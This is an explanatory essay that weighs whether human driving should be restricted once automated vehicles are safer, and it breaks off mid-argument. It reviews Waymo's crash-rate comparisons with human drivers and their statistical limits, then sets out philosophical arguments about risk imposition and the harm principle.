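# Should human driving be restricted once automated vehicles are demonstrably safer?

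## What restricting human driving would mean

Restricting human driving means using law or price to reduce, confine or end people's control of vehicles on public roads. Supporters argue that once a machine can make the same journey with less danger to everyone nearby, a person who still insists on driving exposes others to an avoidable risk, and the state may then have grounds to intervene. Opponents dispute whether the machines really are safer, whether a small avoidable risk wrongs anybody, whether such a wrong would justify coercion, and whether an automated ride replaces what people get out of driving.

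### The vehicles in question

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a Skeptic magazine article that defends the technology, describes them as follows. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control. A Level 2 system handles both while the person watches continuously and stays responsible. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver, but only within a defined domain of places, speeds and weather. The best-known examples are the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's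 parent, Alphabet. A Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a person could, and none is in service.

The debate about restricting human driving concerns only Level 5 vehicles and Level 4 vehicles within the conditions they are designed for. An automated vehicle (AV) here means one that does all the driving, so that nobody inside needs to watch the road. A Level 2 car does not qualify because it still needs a human driver, and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Google dropped a semi-automated motorway system and turned to full automation after an employee testing it in 2013 fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour. Level 2 crashes also reflect how a person and a machine work together, so they are a different kind of evidence from Level 4 crashes, which reflect the machine alone.

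The limits on where and in what conditions a Level 4 vehicle can drive also apply to any restriction on human driving that relies on it. If AVs work well in a city with wide, dry streets, that may justify limiting human driving there, but it doesn't justify limiting it on a mountain road in snow.

In late 2026 driverless services carry passengers mainly in the United States and China. Waymo operated in 14 US cities in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). China's largest operator is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu. Its rivals include WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta (*Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating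 road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). Apollo Go also runs a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi, according to the car-industry news service Gasgoo. In London, three companies were still testing, and one of them, Wayve, had begun to take passengers with a safety driver aboard (O'Malley, 2026, *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*). All of these are taxi services, so a resident who gave up driving for one of them would hire rides rather than own a self-driving car.

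### How many people die on the roads

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's July 2026 release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*. Crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. More than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and motorcyclists alone accounted for nearly a third of all deaths. This matters for an argument about risk to others because a pedestrian gets no benefit from the car that hits her.

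The location of road deaths weakens the case for restriction. Low- and middle-income countries have 92% of the world's road deaths and around 60% of its vehicles, according to WHO's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (May 2026). Apart from China, driverless taxis now run only in rich countries, so restricting human driving where they run would affect only a small share of the world's road deaths.

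Human driving has also been getting safer, almost entirely without AVs. iRAP's *WHO new data*, a note from a road-safety charity, reports that the number of road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, while deaths per person fell by 21%. The world added more than a billion motor vehicles over the same years.

The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 in 2024. The death rate fell from 1.19 to 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. NHTSA's newest estimate, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02. That rate is not directly comparable with the full-year rates because the second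 half of the year tends to be deadlier. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

The rate also varies widely by state. NHTSA estimated a 2025 rate of 0.47 in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. Anyone who proposes to restrict human driving because machines are safer has to specify which human driving they would restrict and where.

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years covers half a million miles. At the 2025 fatality rate, that much driving is associated with about 0.0055 deaths on average, or one death for every 180 or so such drivers, and some of those deaths would be the drivers' own. The toll is very large across a country but small per driver, and much of the philosophical disagreement starts from which of the two numbers a writer considers relevant.

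### Forms a restriction could take

The word "ban" comes up most often, but there are at least five quite different instruments:

- A ban on driving on public roads would make it an offence for a person to drive there, and would leave private land and race tracks alone.
- A ban on selling cars that people can drive would let owners keep the cars they have, so that human driving faded out as those cars wore out.
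- Zones or lanes closed to human drivers would apply only in particular places, such as a city centre or one lane of a motorway.
- A tax would leave everyone free to drive and charge them for doing it, by the mile or by the year.
- Higher liability would make human drivers pay more when they injure someone, which most of them would notice as a higher insurance premium.

Someone can consistently reject a ban on human driving but accept taxes or liability rules that discourage it. A ban on driving on public roads applies to every driver from the day it takes effect. A ban on selling human-driven cars doesn't affect people who already own one, so it takes full effect only once those cars wear out. Taxes and liability stop only people who can't or won't pay, so they restrict liberty less but burden the poor more.

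An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argues for the strictest restriction, which is to remove human drivers from public roads once automated vehicles are safe enough to allow there in large numbers, so that society gets the full safety benefit. It compares this to smoking, which many people enjoy but the law forbids in public places to protect others. People who love driving could still do it in designated places. The comparison helps show what a road ban would and would not forbid, but it overlooks that many people depend on driving to get to work. The article partly acknowledges this by suggesting that fares for automated taxis might vary with ability to pay.

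Most of the bills legislators have proposed would restrict automated vehicles (AVs) rather than human driving. In New York, state senator Luis Sepúlveda's "Take the Wheel Act" would require a person to drive every for-hire vehicle, and its stated purposes include protecting drivers' livelihoods. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human drivers aboard heavy automated trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023. Skeptic treats such bills as de facto bans on AVs, which is fair for the New York bill, since a taxi that a person must drive is not automated.

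### From a remark on stage to a philosophical question

The idea of restricting human driving reached a wide public on 17 March 2015, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke at a developer conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. He said that in the distant future "people may outlaw driving cars because it's too dangerous", and he called a car with a person at the wheel a "two-ton death machine". He also said that he viewed automated driving as almost a solved problem and that "we'll be there in a few years" (Fortune, 2015).

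Tesla was then selling the Model S as a driver's car, and Korosec (2015) described the stir the remark caused among its owners. Within hours Musk qualified it on Twitter. He wrote that the public might outlaw human-driven cars once automated ones were safer, adding "Hopefully not", and that Tesla strongly favoured letting people drive their own cars and always would. CIO's *Tesla's Elon Musk says driving may someday be illegal* reported both statements. Together they amount to a forecast about public opinion that he did not welcome.

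An early academic response came from REINS, a Utrecht University research project on responsible intelligent systems. Its *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* noted Musk's estimate that the switch to automated cars might take about 20 years, and questioned his comparison of such cars to elevators. An elevator makes no decisions that anyone would call moral, but the researchers thought it much less clear whether the same is true of a car in traffic.

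For some years that second issue drew attention away from the first. Writers on the ethics of AVs concentrated on emergencies, asking whether a car should swerve into one person to spare five, or put its own passengers ahead of people on the pavement. These cases were adapted from the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. According to The Conversation, the focus on emergencies hid the larger question of whether people should go on driving at all.

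Between 2016 and 2025 a number of academics took up that question. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) argued that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless vehicles pose less risk than human drivers do to third parties (people other than the driver, such as pedestrians or those in other cars). In *Automated cars meet human drivers*, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2020) considered roads shared by AVs and human drivers, and suggested that technology might make human driving more like robotic driving. The same year, Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll published *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* Musk had predicted what voters might do, while the philosophers asked whether voters would be justified in doing it.

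### Four terms the argument relies on

One example can illustrate all four. A woman drives herself home across a city every evening, although an AV would cost the same and, we assume, be much less likely to crash.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. If a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist's pain and lost wages are an externality of her driving, except for whatever she or her insurer pays. Her own broken arm is not, because she bears that cost herself. Economists also apply the idea to risk. If each trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing someone else $1 million in uncompensated harm, each trip has an external cost of $1.

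Risk imposition is exposing another person to a chance of harm without that person's consent. A driver does this to every pedestrian she passes, even though nearly all her trips end without incident. A friend who accepts a lift from her has more or less agreed to the risk, but the pedestrian has not. The term overlaps with externality, but an economist who finds an external cost asks how large it is and who should pay it, while a philosopher who finds a risk imposition asks whether the driver was entitled to impose it at all, even if she can pay.

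Paternalism means limiting people's choices against their will for their own good. Seat-belt laws for adults are the standard driving example. If the state took away a driver's car because she might kill herself in it, that would be paternalism, but taking it away because she might kill a cyclist would not be, even though the law would be the same and she would still lose her car. Many proposals rest on both reasons, and it takes some care to see how much each contributes.

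The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. It clearly permits laws against drunk driving and rules out a law against sober adults driving alone on their own land. The woman's commute falls somewhere in between, because the chance that she hurts someone on any given evening is tiny, and the principle as Mill stated it does not specify how likely a harm must be before the state may act. Counting every chance of harm, however small, would also rule out the AV, since it too will sometimes hit people. A defender of restriction therefore needs either a risk threshold or a comparison between her risk and the AV's.

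## How automated and human driving are compared for safety

Claims that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers compare two crash rates that come from different kinds of records. Operators have had to report almost every collision involving their driverless cars, however minor, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. Nearly all the usable evidence concerns Waymo, the only large operator that publishes how many miles its cars travel with no human driver aboard. The industry calls these rider-only miles, though the cars are often empty.

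### Building the comparison

Crash data for automated vehicles come from reports that NHTSA has required operators to file since 2021 under a federal rule, the Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact, however slight. One operator reported a car that had scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. Crash data for human drivers come from state police records, which leave out such minor incidents because drivers usually have to report only crashes that hurt someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage.

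Analysts therefore start by choosing a kind of crash that both sets of records capture in much the same way. On its public safety page, Waymo uses crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its own car, and counts the crash regardless of who caused it. In June 2026, an SUV going at high speed in Scottsdale, Arizona, hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo still had to report the crash. Counting such crashes is fair because the human crash rate used as the benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

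Researchers then divide crash counts by distance driven, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives more safely. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crashes per mile had fallen.

An AV fleet's crash rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each of them has had a crash in 100 miles. An AV fleet's record resembles the second figure because it includes only the fleet's own cars and miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower number as the benchmark would make an AV fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to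 human drivers, as it is.

Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched cars either. That treats both sides alike, but it leaves out crashes that a Waymo contributes to without being touched. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of the company's federal crash reports, describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

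Safety comparisons need to account for where miles are driven as well as how many. According to Waymo, human drivers are in 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets and excluding freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because a taxi service that works mostly in dense districts, where people crash more per mile, would otherwise look less safe than it is. The weighting can't account for people crashing more late at night, because the human mileage data are available only as annual averages.

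The last step corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to count about 100 crashes for every 68 in the records. This national estimate may not fit every city, but without the correction Waymo's advantage would only shrink from 82% to 74%, as the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers over its miles would drop from about 1,024 to about 696. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If people fail to report some of those too, its advantage there is larger than the published figure.

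Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, adjusted for the reporting gap by removing automated-vehicle crashes that nobody would normally report, rather than adding missing human crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter because they happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged that only 22% of the 736 might have been reported.

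Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the gap varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles, 35% in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The method depends on judgement and, according to the paper, is unsustainable as fleets grow. But it corrects for under-reporting quite differently from Waymo's method and produces a similar result for injuries.

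### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo published the results for those miles in September, and they were still its latest in early December. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered them when they came out. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

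| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
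| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The pedestrian and cyclist rows matter most for an argument about risk to others, since those people are never inside the Waymo. The results have also been steady. In its previous release, which covered driving through March, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer of each of the other two main kinds.

Waymo's injury record is weakest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. A few happened after the Waymo appeared to brake for no reason. Even so, Teoh and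 colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, a larger reduction because an automated vehicle can do less about an inattentive driver behind it than about its own driving.

### How much of this could be luck

Three serious crashes is a small number, and a fleet with the same underlying risk might have had one or seven. Statisticians treat counts of rare, independent events as following a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. For an observed count of 3, the exact 95% interval for the true average is about 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by the 58 crashes expected gives 1.1% and 15.1% of the human rate. On this evidence, Waymo's serious crash rate is about 85% to 99% lower than that of human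 drivers.

That calculation treats the benchmark as exact. This is reasonable as far as random error goes, because the human figure rests on billions of miles, and Waymo shows with an earlier set of its data that once the benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, adding more barely changes the interval. Systematic error is a bigger concern. If the benchmark were twice the true rate, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes over those miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall to 90%, with an interval from about 70% to 98%.

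Missing cases could also change the figure. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more confirmed cases would double the count and cut the advantage from 95% to 90%. None of these changes would come close to eliminating the difference.

Chance has little effect on comparisons of the more common kinds of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of only 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than with human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types of crash they examined.

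### Why deaths are harder to settle

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can drive an enormous distance before its record means much. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far. Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Suppose AVs were exactly as deadly as human drivers, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. R would then be 0.9999999891. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than that, it has to drive so far without a death that an equally deadly fleet would have managed it only 5% of the time:

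n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the required distance, but that distance assumes no deaths. It rises to about 435 million miles if there has been one death and 578 million if there have been two. Estimating the death rate takes even more miles than showing that it is below a ceiling. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By their test, showing that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate is safer would take about 5 billion miles.

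Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to the federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, according to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The total may now be higher. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions a fatal collision in September 2026 but doesn't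 make clear which one it means.

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by those two crashes. He told Zipper that the result was worse than the average American driver's record of about one death every 80 million miles. The arithmetic is right, but two crashes are too few to support the conclusion. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance and would have two or more about 40% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes rates far better and far worse than the human one. The comparison also uses different denominators, because national figures divide deaths by the miles of all vehicles, whereas deaths in Waymo's crashes with other people's vehicles are divided by Waymo's miles alone.

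Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it publishes no separate death rate. It reports deaths together with serious injuries, which Zipper criticises because records of serious injuries are more likely to be incomplete than records of deaths. Waymo's reason for combining them is valid but limited. If it counted serious injuries alone, a car that killed people instead of injuring them would look safe.

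A robotaxi fleet that has very few serious crashes should also have few deaths, unless its crashes are unusually lethal. Henry Liu, who directs a transportation research centre at the University of Michigan, has suggested that they could be, because passengers in hired cars are less likely to wear seat belts. Waymo requires seat belts. The three serious crashes include any deaths that police recorded, but three crashes are too few to test Liu's idea.

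Waymo researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but because the test included only crashes that humans had, it can't show whether the software would cause deaths in ways that humans don't.

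Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo's total rose by about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach 2 billion, though a growing fleet would reach it sooner.

### Limits of the evidence and the replies

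The most common complaint is that Waymo evaluates its own safety. In January 2026 Liu told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of AV safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the data it publishes, which include its mileage and a list of federal report numbers that lets anyone redo the calculations, and several of its papers have been peer-reviewed. The IIHS study, published six months after Liu spoke, answers much of his objection because its authors judged every crash themselves. But they still relied on mileage that Waymo supplied and crash narratives that the companies wrote, so a company that hid crashes or inflated its mileage could mislead them too. The safeguard against hidden crashes is the federal rule, under which NHTSA can investigate and act against an operator whose reports are inconsistent.

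Insurance claims allow a safety comparison that doesn't depend on police reports, and insurers have a financial reason to work out who should pay. A study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re covered 3.8 million Waymo miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. A later study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with only human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and warning systems explain little of the difference. Waymo was a partner in both studies, so although the claims data came from outside the company, the analysis was not fully independent.

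These comparisons apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) notes that the IIHS comparison excludes interstates and freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's own figures also exclude them because it has driven few miles there. Analysts cited by Quartz say the cars run only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Liu says most of those roads have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. None of the five cities gets much snow. The comparison is fair for those streets because the benchmark covers the same cities and kinds of road, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform on a rural highway in winter.

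Hubbard reported in November that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This could make its cars look safer than they are, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. It also points out that its injury figures include people outside the car. These points largely answer the concern.

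Crash rates per mile driven also don't account for the extra driving robotaxis do without passengers. If half their miles are empty, carrying someone one mile takes about two miles of driving. A person who switches from her own car to a robotaxi then cuts the risk of an injury crash per mile travelled by about 64% instead of 82%, and of a serious one by about 90% instead of 95%.

Robotaxis could also add traffic by drawing people away from buses or leading them to take trips they would otherwise have skipped. Based on Waymo's figures, total injury crashes fall if every 100 robotaxi miles replace more than about 18 miles of human driving.

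Some critics doubt that a safety record built up over years describes the cars now on the road, because companies update the software often. Koopman thinks they should "reset the odometer" after each major change. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had been driving past stopped school buses, and the engineer Missy Cummings suggested a faulty update might be to blame. Waymo says it tests every major release before deploying it, and that splitting its data by version would leave too few miles per version for a useful comparison. Both points are fair, so a regulator deciding whether to restrict human driving would want fresh figures after each large update and would have to accept wide margins of error in the early months.

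Cummings also wants companies to disclose how much remote staff help the cars. This matters less for comparing crash rates than it may seem, because the rates already reflect that help. It would matter more if a company expanded its fleet without adding remote staff.

Waymo's results are weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Of the US robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Tesla or Zoox. Tesla also redacts the narratives in its federal crash reports. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the government releases no public crash data. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) likewise argues that a crash by Uber or Cruise need not be evidence about Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost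 its California permit after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023, and the company later closed. The evidence that AVs are safer therefore covers only one operator so far, and a law that treated every AV as equally safe would go beyond it.

Crash counts also leave out harms that involve no crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that Waymos have parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

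### Safer than whom

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all human driving in the places it serves, including drunk, speeding and distracted driving. The company defends this benchmark as a practical way to show how the number of crashes changes when its cars take over some of the driving. But the average describes most drivers poorly. If ten people drive the same distance, and nine have 5 crashes each while the tenth has 55, the average is 10. An AV that has 8 crashes over that distance is safer than the average driver, and moving all ten people into AVs would cut the total from 100 crashes to 80. However, nine of the ten would then be riding in a car that crashes more often than they did.

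Sparrow and Howard think real driving looks something like this, since a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most deaths. They find that how safe AVs must be before anyone should promote them depends on one's ethics. A utilitarian judges a policy by its total effects, so AVs should come in as soon as they are safer than the average driver, because fewer people will then die. A Kantian holds that nobody's safety may be traded for someone else's gain, so AVs should wait until they are safer than most drivers, or perhaps than the best one.

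Sparrow and Howard side with the utilitarian on public policy. They argue that any transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that holding AVs back until they match the best driver would risk many lives to spare a few. They also expect the dispute to be short, because a company that can build a car safer than the average driver should soon be able to build one safer than the best.

Another reply to the Kantian, which they don't make, is that some of the careful drivers' 5 crashes in the example happen because the tenth driver hits them. If he stops driving, those crashes become rarer, and the nine may have fewer crashes overall even in cars that drive slightly worse than they do. That depends on how many of their crashes he was causing. This reply also suggests a narrower policy of taking only him off the road.

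Their dispute is about letting AVs onto the market, where a careful driver can decline to buy one. The question gets harder when the law requires her to use one. If she drives better than the AV, the requirement raises the risk to her and the people around her, so in her case safety counts against the rule. The next section considers whether a driver who is less safe than the AV does wrong by driving.

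Sober, attentive drivers set a higher standard than average drivers. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles per death, compared with roughly 75 million for all US drivers in 2022. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. There is no comparable benchmark for injuries, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

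Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the average. If careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would be 64% lower than theirs per mile. Allowing for the miles Waymo drives empty, the gap per mile travelled by a passenger would shrink to about 29%. For serious crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 79% lower after both adjustments. These figures are rough, since careful drivers may not have exactly half the average risk, but for minor injuries, Waymo's large lead over the average driver could be a modest one over a good driver.

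In its internal testing, Waymo uses as a benchmark a careful human driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and looking at the hazard when it appears. This benchmark can miss the care a driver takes before a hazard appears, as a crash in Santa Monica shows. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school during drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, which is more than a person could have managed, and the child had only minor injuries. Waymo may well be right about the braking, but a careful parent on that street might have been doing 10 miles per hour before the child appeared.

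Streetsblog USA rejects human driving as a safety benchmark, arguing that US driving is so dangerous that beating it is no great achievement. It prefers public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Public transport is a fair alternative to both human-driven and automated cars in cities with good buses and trains.

The Kantian's strictest standard, the best driver, is hard to use because the best drivers are hard to identify from their crash records. At the injury crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a person who drives half a million miles in a lifetime will be in about 1.9 injury crashes on average, but roughly one average driver in seven would be in none by luck alone. A spotless record is therefore weak evidence of exceptional skill, and a law that exempted the best drivers would need another way to identify them.

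## The argument that driving by hand becomes wrong

The arguments in this section are about what a person ought to do, whatever the law says, when she would endanger others more by driving than by taking an automated vehicle. Someone can think it wrong for her to drive and still oppose a ban, much as most people think it wrong to lie to a friend but don't want it made illegal.

Anyone who thinks driving by hand becomes wrong once automated vehicles (AVs) are safer has to explain why it was permissible before. Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, observe that philosophers use driving as a standard example of a danger people may impose on one another, and that most would reject a theory of risk that ruled it out. A person's driving is no more dangerous after AVs arrive than it was before, and the only change is that she now has a safer alternative.

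### Drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard begin with the claim that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others without their consent. They are tempted to deny the second right entirely but don't, because people accept such risks in everyday life. Every driver endangers other people, and governments allow higher speeds than they would if they cared only about safety.

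Sparrow and Howard settle on a narrower claim, that people accept the danger necessary for the transport and convenience that motor travel provides but resent any danger beyond that. As evidence, they cite strong public support for laws against drunk driving and growing support for laws against smoking around others. Until now, travelling by car has meant accepting the mistakes of sober drivers. Once a machine can provide the same travel with fewer mistakes, a person who drives adds unnecessary danger. They call her "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" because she compares to the machine as a drunk driver compares to a sober one.

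One objection is that speed limiters would also save many lives, yet the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard reply that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, while automation frees them from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse automation. They may be right about that, but if adding needless danger is wrong, refusing a cheap speed limiter is also wrong, however much the public sympathizes.

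Sparrow and Howard's evidence about public attitudes has a similar weakness. Resentment of drunk drivers reflects people's beliefs about risk, which might be mistaken or might not extend to careful drivers. Bhargava and Berkey complain that Sparrow and Howard offer no further argument for the comparison, and they doubt that a robot can act wrongly at all. They try to supply the missing argument.

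### Four conditions and one principle

Bhargava and Berkey grant that ordinary driving is acceptable today. They argue that it will stop being acceptable if four conditions come true:

- Availability: AVs are as easy for consumers to get as ordinary cars.
- Cost: AVs cost about the same as ordinary cars.
- Effectiveness: AVs serve the purposes people usually have in travelling by car about as well and as reliably.
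- Safety: travelling in an AV puts less risk of death and injury on others than driving does.

They count only Level 5 vehicles as AVs, but they judge driving trip by trip. Their reasoning therefore also applies to a Level 4 robotaxi on any journey it can make, if the four conditions hold for that journey. Sparrow and Howard require only Level 4 cars that can handle cities and paved country roads.

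The argument itself has five steps:

1. Whatever a person's purpose, if one means to it puts a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others than another means that is equally available, about as effective and about as costly, that person must not use the riskier means.
2. Driving puts a significantly higher risk on others than travelling in an AV.
3. AVs serve the purposes of car travel at least as well as driving does.
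4. So once AVs are as easy to get as ordinary cars, driving puts a significantly higher risk on others than another means that works about as well.
5. So once AVs also cost about the same, people must not drive for those purposes.

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the conditions, so if the conditions hold, the argument depends almost entirely on step 1, which we can call the equal-cost principle.

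The safety condition is slightly too weak to support step 2, because it requires only less risk and step 2 requires significantly less. An AV that was 1% safer would meet the condition without supporting the step. Bhargava and Berkey narrow this gap by suggesting that even a 5% or 10% greater risk is significant when imposed on large populations.

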